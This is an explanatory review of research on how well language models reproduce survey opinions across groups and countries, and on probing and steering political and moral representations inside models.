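An average moral rating doesn't show who holds which view. Opinion surveys do, because they record how many people chose each answer, along with details such as respondents' age, party and religion. Since 2022, researchers have asked language models survey questions and compared their answers with those of real respondents. Models often come fairly close to the average for a country or group, but they are much worse at reproducing the disagreement within it or the answers of any one person.

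### Silicon sampling

People who write online are not a cross-section of any country, so a model trained on their text won't match a country's opinions by default. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed a way around this, which they called silicon sampling. They turned the details of real survey respondents into short first-person backstories and had GPT-3 continue each one. One backstory includes the lines "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." If V is a vote and B a backstory, the estimate for the whole population is

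P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

GPT-3 estimates P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a backstory, and the survey provides P(B), the share of people with that backstory. So the mix of people comes from the survey instead of the internet. The method still depends on GPT-3 predicting the votes of each kind of person well. Because GPT-3 was a base model, any success at this came from pretraining.

The researchers tested it on the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Each backstory gave up to ten facts, including race, gender, age, party, ideology and church attendance, and ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two main candidates and counted the more likely one as the vote.

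| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican vote, survey respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican vote, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3 matches the respondent, everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-3 matches the respondent, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-3 matches the respondent, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The overall match is less impressive than it looks because the backstories include party and ideology, so a rule that assigns every Republican's vote to the Republican candidate would also do well. That rule doesn't help with independents, and for them GPT-3 was only slightly better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

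GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have copied the 2020 results. In 2024, Kozlowski and colleagues went further by asking GPT-3 about policies on COVID-19, which emerged after the text ended. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), the model reproduced the differences between the parties in 84% of cases. It must have inferred them from older disagreements, perhaps about government and personal freedom.

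Argyle and colleagues also tested whether readers could tell GPT-3's text from a person's and identify the writer's supposed party. They had GPT-3 list four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and showed 2,873 people a mixture of its lists and human-written ones. Readers attributed 61.7% of the human-written lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to people. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human-written lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

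In the last test, GPT-3 received a person's real answers to eleven questions and produced the twelfth. The researchers used Cramér's V to measure how strongly pairs of answers were associated, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 when one answer determines the other. The average difference in Cramér's V between GPT-3 and people was only −0.026, though positive and negative differences partly cancel. The test was also easier than simulating a whole person, because eleven of every twelve answers were real. Argyle and colleagues expected to match groups and did not claim the method could simulate a particular individual.

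### OpinionQA and its measure of distance

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked which opinions a model gives when the prompt doesn't assign it a persona. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, on topics from abortion to automation, along with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option's letter as the next token.

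Most of the questions have ordered options, such as a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so an answer one step from the public's should count as closer than an answer two steps away. The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Each movement is measured as the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps.

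Suppose 60% of people choose the first of three options, 30% the second and 10% the third, while a model gives them 90%, 10% and 0%. Moving 20% from the second option to the first costs 0.2. Moving 10% from the third to the first, two steps away, costs another 0.2, so the distance is 0.4. With N options the distance can't exceed N − 1, which is 2 here, and the score for the question is

alignment = 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8

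A model's overall score is the average over all questions. "Alignment" in this sense means only that two sets of opinions are similar.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The table gives scores for three OpenAI models. Davinci is the large base GPT-3 model, ada is a much smaller one, and text-davinci-003 had further training on human feedback.

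| Group | Ada | Davinci | Text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Base models were closest to moderates and people with low incomes. Text-davinci-003 matched the opinions of every group in the table less closely than davinci did, and the drop was largest for conservatives. It was closer to liberals and people with high incomes than to other groups, which many commentators have taken to mean that human feedback made models liberal, but it was further than davinci from even the very liberal.

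Much of the drop came from narrower answers. Text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It gave approval of Joe Biden more than 99%, for instance, though no large group of voters supports him at that level. The option it rated most likely tended to be the most common view among liberals and moderates.

Feedback training doesn't always have this effect, since AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to its base models. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

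Santurkar and colleagues then told the models to imitate each of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group, but by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched the groups they had matched badly before less well than the others. Without such prompts, all the models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. No model was consistently on one side, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

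### How the format affects the answer

Ada is the smallest of the three models in the table, yet it has the highest score in every row. It was also the only model that did not improve when told which group to imitate. The likely reason is that a model can score well by spreading its probability evenly over the options. In the example with three options, a model that has learned nothing and gives each option a third has a distance of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.75. A model that has learned what most people think and puts all its probability on that answer also gets 0.75.

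Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner pursued this problem in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) by putting questions from a US census survey to dozens of models. The models' answers depended heavily on the order of the options and the letters attached to them. When the researchers corrected for this by shuffling the options, the answers were close to evenly spread. Models seemed most similar to the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread, whatever text the models had trained on.

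Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the options and reworded the prompts, and their results held up, but shuffling does not remove the advantage of spreading probability evenly across the options. The high scores of base models on OpinionQA are therefore weak evidence of what those models had learned about the public, and the lower scores of text-davinci-003 don't show that it had lost that knowledge.

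Newer models are still sensitive to the order of answer options. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversed the options for two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This changed 10% to 11% of their answers to questions about American attitudes, whereas repeating an identical prompt changed only 1% to 3%. On questions about values from many countries, reversing the options changed 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's.

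Requiring a model to choose an option can also create an opinion. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues tested models on a popular online quiz with 62 political statements. Models often answered differently when they could reply freely than when the prompt required a choice, and their answers also changed with the wording of that requirement. In OpinionQA, models trained to avoid taking sides still rarely picked the option to refuse, with rates as low as 1% to 2%. Most chatbot users ask open questions, and Santurkar and colleagues did not settle whether a lean measured with multiple-choice questions would also appear in answers to such questions.

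### Opinions in other countries

GPT-3 was trained mostly on English text, much of it American. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), Rebecca Johnson and colleagues had GPT-3 summarize passages expressing strong values, drawn from several countries. When a passage conflicted with common American opinion, the summary sometimes shifted towards the American view. The researchers picked a small number of texts by hand, so their results don't show how often this happens.

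Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the OpinionQA approach to other countries in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA. Its questions come from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, family and politics in dozens of countries since 1981. By default, an Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country made its answers more similar to those of people there, though sometimes through stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

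Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight post-trained models with people in 66 countries on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model to write out the percentage of people who would choose each option, rather than using its next-token probabilities, and scored the answers with the OpinionQA measure. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788), and not especially close to China, although it is a Chinese model.

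A country can get a high score just because its opinions are typical. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the answers of people in all the countries and compared this average with each country. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were even closer to the world average than to DeepSeek-R1, so their high scores don't mean that the model is biased towards them. Compared with the world average, the model was equally close to the United States, closer to some other rich countries, and further from most of the rest.

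Unlike Durmus and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that language helped. Using the language of the country's own questionnaire improved the match in 82% of their comparisons. These are average scores across the eight models for China:

| Prompt | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about the country | 0.812 | 0.837 |
| Told to answer as someone from China | 0.836 | 0.859 |
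| Also shown five real sets of Chinese answers | 0.860 | 0.877 |

The two studies used different models and different ways of getting an answer, and either difference could explain their conflicting results. The first two rows are more informative because their prompts contain no survey results from China, so the models must already have had more information about Chinese opinion than their default answers in English showed. Their activations may contain even more.

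Liu and colleagues also compared models' answers with those from earlier rounds of the survey, using 75 questions that had stayed the same since the mid-2000s. The models were closest to the most recent answers, as expected for models trained mostly on recent text. By the same reasoning, talkie, which was trained on text from before 1931, should be closer to the outlook of that period.

### Too little disagreement

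In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play respondents from the American election survey and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups. The average ratings were close to the real averages, but individual ratings varied too little from one simulated person to the next. The same prompt also gave different results three months later.

The problem has persisted in later models. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken part in the World Values Survey. They described each person by 14 characteristics, such as age, religion, ethnicity and job, and simulated each one 30 times. The model's average answers were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderately accurate. But the standard deviation of its answers was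 only 23% to 24% of that of the real answers. Asking the questions a few at a time rather than all at once made little difference.

On 8 of the 27 questions, practically every simulated person gave the same answer. When asked how justifiable it is to claim benefits one isn't entitled to, real respondents averaged 2.51 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), with a standard deviation of 2.20, while GPT-5.4 always answered 1. The main exception was homosexuality, where the model's answers kept 66% to 70% of the spread in real responses.

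Some of this would happen even if the model had accurate information about every group. Suppose 70% of people with a certain profile would answer 1. A model that gives the most likely answer for that profile will answer 1 every time and never give the answers of the other 30%.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) objected that this is harmful as well as inaccurate, because it makes groups look more uniform than they are. They compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers varied less than those of real group members, and sometimes resembled what outsiders think about the group more than what its members say.

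Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since in their tests models exaggerated the differences between groups. They measured how much of the variation in answers depends on which group people belong to:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

The two findings are consistent, because reducing the variation within groups raises η² even if the group averages stay the same. If the variation between groups is 1 and the variation within them is 9, η² is 10%. If a model reduces the variation within groups to 1, η² rises to 50%, and group membership looks much more important than it is.

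The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. With Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was more than twice the real one. The models made confidence in banks look far more partisan than it is. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The share of real respondents with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

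### Describing a group and predicting a person

A model can predict how a group's opinions divide without being able to predict what one member thinks. If 60% of people with the same profile choose the first option, 30% the second and 10% the third, predictions based only on the profile can be right at most 60% of the time. To reach 60%, a model has to choose the first option for everyone, so its answers have no spread. If it draws answers at random in the right proportions, the spread is correct, but it matches the individual only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Accuracy about individuals therefore trades off against a realistic spread, and a model's score on one is weak evidence of its score on the other.

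Chen and colleagues tested both with four models, the two from Anthropic and two versions of Llama 3. They used 10 questions from a general survey of Americans and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent, and the model either picked one answer or wrote out a probability for each option. For comparison, the researchers used respondents they had set aside to build a lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same characteristics.

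Models matched the population's answers much more closely when they wrote out probabilities. For Sonnet 4.6, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real answers, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, fell from 0.082 to 0.017 on the American questions and from 0.274 to 0.037 on the international ones. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had reported in 2025 that models describe a group's opinions better than they simulate its members.

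No model predicted individuals' answers better than the lookup table. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model tied with it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% to 24.9% for the models when they picked one answer. Using the most likely option from the probabilities the models wrote raised the best score only to 27.7%.

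The lookup table contains nothing about individuals beyond their characteristics, so a lack of personal information can't explain this gap. The models often misidentified the most common answer among people of a given country, age and education. Their good results for the population as a whole hide such errors because they combine everyone who answered a question. The study is a preprint and tested the models on only about 100 respondents per question, but the gap on the international questions is far too large to be due to chance.

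Models predict a person's opinions better when they also have some of that person's other opinions. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a survey taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open models five facts about each respondent and the respondent's answers to 28 questions, then had the models predict the answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, on about 960 respondents from the same survey.

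| Method | Answers right | Spread, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% | |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 47.6% | 67% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 51.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 52.1% | 84% |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 72% |

Without training on this survey, the best model was right 52% of the time, about 6 percentage points less than the random forest. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 46.6%. The 5.5-point difference is modest, but it suggests that the model had learned something about which opinions go together in Taiwan.

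Two of the three language models also kept more of the variation in people's answers than the random forest did. Ku and colleagues conclude that losing variation isn't unique to language models. They are right, because any method that aims for the most likely answer will lose some. But their prompts stated how the whole population had answered each question, so the models didn't need to have learned how much people disagree. Varied answers can also be inaccurate. On a scale from independence to unification with China, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 gave more varied answers than real people, yet the three models were right only 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest.

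Much richer information about a person helps more. In a 2024 study cited by Ku and colleagues, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person. The model matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. For someone who repeats 80% of their answers, the model would get 68% right.

### Which opinions go together

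A simulated population can have the right average on every question and still combine opinions in ways that real people don't. Lam and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were linked in their Singapore data, then checked whether the pairs that were strongly linked among people were also strongly linked in the model's answers. The correlation was 0.57 to 0.69 for questions about ethics and 0.28 to 0.42 for immigration. Resampling the real respondents gave a correlation of almost exactly 1, so chance can't account for the mismatch. The simulated people's views on immigration were less closely connected than those of real people, and their views on ethics were slightly more closely connected.

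When language models simulate Americans, the political opinions they produce are far too consistent. Political scientists have long found that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely hold a consistent set. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) simulated the respondents of three US surveys from their age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among real people. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in opinions as it did among real people.

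The highest figures came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models. The researchers tested it on only one survey, and it answered all the questions in a single reply, which may have made its answers more consistent. Chen and colleagues also found that larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as smaller ones.

Argyle and colleagues had found no such problem with GPT-3, perhaps because most of the answers in their test came from real people. When a model has to generate all of a person's opinions, it tends to infer each one from the person's party, and the errors add up.

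Researchers often try to make simulated people more varied by making the output more random, adding a backstory, or telling the model to avoid stereotypes. Bang and colleagues found that these methods weaken the correlations mostly by making the answers more random. They checked this against a survey in which people had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. With these methods, the people simulated by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real ones.

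Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person randomly chosen lasting traits: how closely they follow politics, how much they care about each of six values, and on which issues they differ from their party. They also adjusted the answers to match published totals for each party. Compared with other methods at the same level of consistency, this one reproduced the correlations best for both open models and all three surveys, although its errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people. The models could roughly predict what a Republican who cares little about tradition would think about several issues, but they rarely produced such a person unless the prompt described one.

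## Political and moral views inside the model, 2025–2026

When a model describes a group's opinions badly, it may lack the information, or it may have it but not use it in its answers. Since 2025, researchers have used linear probes and steering to look for representations of people's political and moral views in models' activations. Nearly all of them found some, but it is less clear how detailed these representations are and whether they affect what models write.

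A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with views, such as differences in vocabulary. Before we call a representation of people's views rich, it should pass four tests:

- It contains more than a position on a single left–right scale.
- It matches data about real people that the researchers did not use to find it.
- Changing it changes the model's answers as predicted.
- It exists in base models, since post-training could otherwise have created it.

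### Politicians on one scale

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, started with the US president and everyone who sat in Congress from 2019 to 2021, 552 politicians in all. Each has a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

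The researchers told three models to generate a statement by each politician and supplied the opening words, such as "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that". They recorded the output x of every attention head and fitted a separate probe to each. Llama-2-7b-chat alone has 1,024 heads. Fitting a probe means finding the weights θ that minimize

Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where yᵢ is the score of politician i. The second term discourages large weights, which tend to fit accidents in the data. The researchers fitted the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

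A linear probe on the best head in Llama ranked the politicians in an order that correlated at 0.854 with the real one. The best heads in Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b reached 0.846 and 0.861. More flexible probes did about equally well, so a linear probe captures most of the relevant information in the activations. As a control, the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians and refitted the probes. The correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes can't fit just any set of labels.

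Much of the correlation could still come from party. In recent Congresses, almost every Democrat has a lower score than almost every Republican. Suppose the parties are the same size and their scores don't overlap. A probe that identified each politician's party but put the members of each party in random order would have a rank correlation of 0.75. If a probe also had a rank correlation of r within each party, its total would be 0.75 + 0.25r, so a total of 0.85 requires an r of only 0.4. The heads seem to carry some information about differences within a party, but less than a reader might infer from 0.85. Shuffling the scores doesn't test for this, because it also breaks the link with party.

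The models might also have memorized the voting scores, which are public. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, with no further training, to 400 American news outlets. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has analysts from the left, right and centre rate articles together. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. Memorized voting scores can't explain these correlations, so the probes also work well on human data they weren't trained on.

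The probes can also track the political slant of a text as the model writes it. In an essay Mistral wrote on abortion, one probe scored a passage about a woman's right to make decisions about her body as liberal and a passage about ending a human life as conservative. The probe therefore seems to detect the viewpoint of the current passage rather than an opinion of the model's own. The researchers judged these examples by eye and left a systematic check for later.

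To steer the models, the researchers added each probe's weights to the output of its head, scaled by a strength α and by the usual spread of the head's activations. They had the models write about nine issues with α from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative), which produced 1,134 short essays. GPT-4o, whose ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people, rated the slant of each essay on a seven-point scale. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and slant was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. With α beyond 30, the text became incoherent.

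The directions therefore affect the output, but the experiment can't separate a change of view from a change of wording. An essay can sound more conservative because it uses phrases that conservatives use. On gun control and climate change, liberal steering also made the essays much longer, so it changed more than the position they took. A stricter test would check whether steering also changes how the model predicts a vote or answers a factual question about policy. Zhang (2025) points out in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it is unclear how such directions contribute to a model's decisions.

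The study was designed to look for only one scale. All three models had also gone through post-training, so the study can't show that the scale came from predicting text.

### More than one kind of left and right

A single left-right scale suits American politicians, who mostly vote with their party, but Kim and colleagues warned that it might fit less polarized countries badly. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports some left-wing economic policies. A probe trained on the labels "left" and "right" has to treat such a party as one or the other.

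Hu and colleagues found a similar mixture inside Llama 3. They plotted the model's activations for statements supporting free markets, which they counted as right-wing, and statements supporting civil liberty, which they counted as left-wing. The two sets partly overlapped, perhaps because both argue for leaving people alone. A single left–right direction would therefore have to separate some statements that the model represents as similar.

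They therefore wrote about 10,000 statements on 17 topics and divided them among four scales:

| Scale | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Markets |
| Diplomatic | International outlook | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Social | Progress | Tradition |

In each of eight open models, the researchers used three methods to calculate a vector for every scale. They could use the vectors to identify the leaning of new statements, including statements from other sources. Adding the vectors to the activations changed the leaning of the models' text.

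This is better evidence of detail than one scale can give, but the researchers chose the four scales and wrote statements to fit them, so a model that separates these statements might not organize political opinions in the same way. The statements also don't record who holds each position, so the study doesn't test whether the model represents the views of real groups. Topics such as guns and abortion are more central to politics in the United States than in most countries. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) goes beyond American data, using components that encode political parties in seven models to predict preferences in six national elections.

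### The answers of 22 groups

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (2026), went further and tried to read whole sets of survey answers from the activations. They covered 22 demographic groups and a wide range of topics, and reported that the internal readings were 52% to 66% closer to people's answers than the models' outputs were. Of all the studies, this makes the strongest case that models contain much more information about opinions than their outputs show.

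A secondary source, the Paper Notes website's summary of *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, describes the method. Each prompt names a group and asks a question from the Pew surveys that also supplied OpinionQA. A probe uses softmax to turn the activation vector at one layer into a probability for each answer option. The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the questions and tested them on questions they had held back. They measured the distance between the real answers π and the predicted answers π̂ with the KL divergence:

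KL = Σ π(k) · ln(π(k) / π̂(k))

Suppose 60% of a group chooses the first of two options, while the model's next-token probabilities give that option 85% and the probe gives it 76%. The divergence for the model's output is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.85) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.15), or 0.183.

| Prediction | First option | Second option | Divergence from the real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 85% | 15% | 0.183 |
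| Probe | 76% | 24% | 0.062 |
| Equal split | 50% | 50% | 0.020 |

The probe reduces the divergence by 66%, the top of the reported range, but its estimate is still off by 16 percentage points. As on OpinionQA, predicting an equal split can score well without any knowledge of the group, and here it scores better than either estimate. That prediction would do badly on a question that divides people 90 to 10, where its divergence would be 0.368.

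A trained probe can lower the divergence just by being less confident than the model's output. The probe learns from several hundred questions how lopsided survey answers usually are and how often people pick the first option, while the model's output has had no such training. The improvement of 52% to 66% therefore combines information from the activations with information from the surveys. To separate them, we would need to know how well the model's output does after a similar correction for overconfidence. Other useful controls would be a probe on an untrained network, like the one in the Othello study, and a probe that receives only the words of the question and the name of the group.

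Testing on new questions rules out the simplest objection, that the probe memorized the answers. The probe's small size also helps, since a two-option probe has only 8,192 weights. The activations seem likely to contain real information about group opinions, but we can't tell how much from the reported percentages.

### Where the gap arises

Jahanparast and colleagues found that the information appears quickly in the middle layers, and they traced the gap to the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. According to the Paper Notes summary, probes improved up to about layer 15 of 32 and were just as good at the last layer, so the later layers did not lose the information. Retraining only Llama's unembedding on survey answers reduced the divergence of its output by 61.8% on two-option questions and by 46.4% on three-option questions.

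The second result follows almost directly from the first. A probe at the last layer multiplies the final vector by one set of weights per option and applies softmax, and the unembedding does the same with one set of weights per token. If a good probe exists at that layer, putting its weights in the unembedding should make the output about as good as the probe's. Pretraining also does little to train the model to match the probability of the letter "A" to the share of Democrats who would choose it, so what looks like suppressed knowledge may be the result of an unembedding trained for a different task.

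The size of the gap also depends on how the model's output is measured. The researchers compared their probes with next-token probabilities, but Chen and colleagues found that models match a population much better when they write out percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines cases in which these two kinds of output give different most likely answers for the same group and question. Asking a model for percentages may therefore reveal some of the information that a probe finds.

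The gap also appears on questions that have correct answers. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), researchers trained one probe to find the correct answer to a question and another to find the model's answer. The first probe showed that the activations contained knowledge that the models failed to use. Multiple-choice questions may be a poor way to get information out of a model, whatever the subject.

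### Information that hardly affects the answer

Jahanparast and colleagues also tested whether the internal information influences the output. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features were active almost only when the prompt mentioned a particular group. The researchers switched off the features for one group, switched on those for another, and measured how much the model's answers changed.

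The Paper Notes summary gives the results on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (the answers matched the model's own answers for the second group). The average over 17 pairs of groups was 0.44. Changing the group from people without a high-school diploma to college graduates scored 0.94. Changing it from Protestants to atheists scored 0.63, and the reverse scored 0.37. The researchers left out ideological groups because no features were selective enough, although Kim and colleagues had found ideology easy to read from attention heads.

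These scores compare the steered answers with the model's other answers, not with people's answers. If a model has a crude stereotype of atheists, perfect steering would reproduce it. A feature that responds to the word "atheist" shows only that the model has identified which group the prompt names, not that it contains accurate information about the group's opinions.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests whether information about demographic groups that can be read from a model's activations also affects its answers. The researchers measured how far apart groups are in their real answers to Pew surveys, and compared those distances with the distances between the same groups in the model's activations at 1,089 places in the network. Information about groups could be readable, and arranged much as it was in the surveys, yet have little effect on the model's answers. Changing the group named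 in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error, and not towards the new group's real answers. For example, a prediction that was off by 0.20 would move by less than 0.004.

Steering can succeed even when a model normally makes weak use of group information. Jahanparast and colleagues multiplied the features they switched on by 5 to 25, according to the summary, so the features were much stronger than in normal use. Their scale also measures movement relative to the difference between the model's answers for two groups, so if that difference is tiny, a tiny change can produce a high score. However, Chen and colleagues found that newer models exaggerate the differences between groups, so not all models make weak use of group information.

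Jahanparast and colleagues' study does better than the others on detail and on unseen human data, but the evidence that it concerns pretraining is weaker, because the largest reductions in divergence, 82% and 71%, came from Vicuna, a chat model. Post-training may have made Vicuna's outputs less like survey answers while leaving the information in the model, but we would need to compare it with the matching base model to find out.

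### Directions for moral concerns

Studies of moral views have made more use of base models. Most rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed to explain why people disagree about morality. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. The theory calls care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" because they hold communities together. Conservatives tend to give the binding concerns more weight than liberals do. Some psychologists reject the theory and argue that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm.

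The moral direction that Schramowski and colleagues found in sentence vectors covered only approval and disapproval. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate direction for each of the five original moral foundations in seven base models and their post-trained versions. They started with short scenes from a psychological test, such as violations of loyalty, then used a language model to expand each category to about 200 scenes. Human experts reviewed the new ones. Another category contained breaches of social convention that aren't moral wrongs.

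The direction for a foundation is the difference between the average activations for its scenes (A) and for the comparison scenes (B), scaled to length 1:

v = (mean of A − mean of B) / ‖mean of A − mean of B‖

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) for scenes about care and (1, 1) for breaches of convention. The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (1, 0). A new text with activation h = (2.5, 4) scores v·h = 2.5. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for both kinds of scene.

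Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They had not used these posts to build the directions. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, posts about the foundation scored higher than the comparison texts. This is good evidence that pretraining alone produces some moral distinctions.

The researchers reported that every combination had an AUC above 0.55, which is a low bar. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison text, so guessing gives 0.5. The gap between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, even the largest gap, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.69, so the comparison text would score higher about three times in ten.

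The figures also come from the best layer for each combination, among the layers where the direction pointed the right way. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers, meaning that posts about a moral concern scored lower than the comparison. Post-training reduced this to 4%. It also widened the gap for care in that model, but it narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, so it didn't strengthen the directions in general.

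Yu and colleagues conclude that their results support the view that morality has several separate foundations. The results can't settle that argument, because a model that recognized only the subjects of the scenes would also have a different direction for each foundation. Scenes about loyalty often involve teams and families, and scenes about sanctity often involve food and bodies. Representing these subjects separately would help a model predict text even if harm underlies every human moral judgment.

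### What moral steering changes

Yu and colleagues added the directions to the models' activations. In 68 of 70 combinations, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the steering strength. The researchers had derived the directions from scenes rather than from this questionnaire, and they again chose the layer that responded best.

The shifts can be regular but small. Yu and colleagues measured strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations, and found that the models kept their general ability at strengths up to 0.2. They report a slope of 0.41 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so a strength of 0.2 moves its answers by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The post-trained version has a slope of 1.42, for a shift of 0.28 points. For Mistral-7B, the shifts are 0.03 points in the base version and 0.52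 in the post-trained one. In the Qwen models, by contrast, the base versions responded two to four times as strongly as the post-trained ones.

In 17 of 20 combinations, steering with the ten sparse features most similar to a foundation's direction moved the answers more than steering with the direction itself. The features were also more specific than the five foundations. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, for example, some of the features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

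A questionnaire about care contains words like "suffering", so a direction that makes such words more prominent might raise the scores without changing anything like a value. The directions also shifted answers to a second questionnaire, based on a different theory of values, and to a question about political views. A purely verbal effect is therefore less likely, though both tests also consist of statements to rate. None of the tests measures whether steering would change how a model handles a dilemma or predicts another person's choice.

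### How moral directions relate to each other

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied how the directions for six moral foundations, including liberty, relate to one another in three base models from the research institute Ai2's OLMo family. For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote moral sentences and paired each with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation on 32 pairs and used the probe's weights as that foundation's direction.

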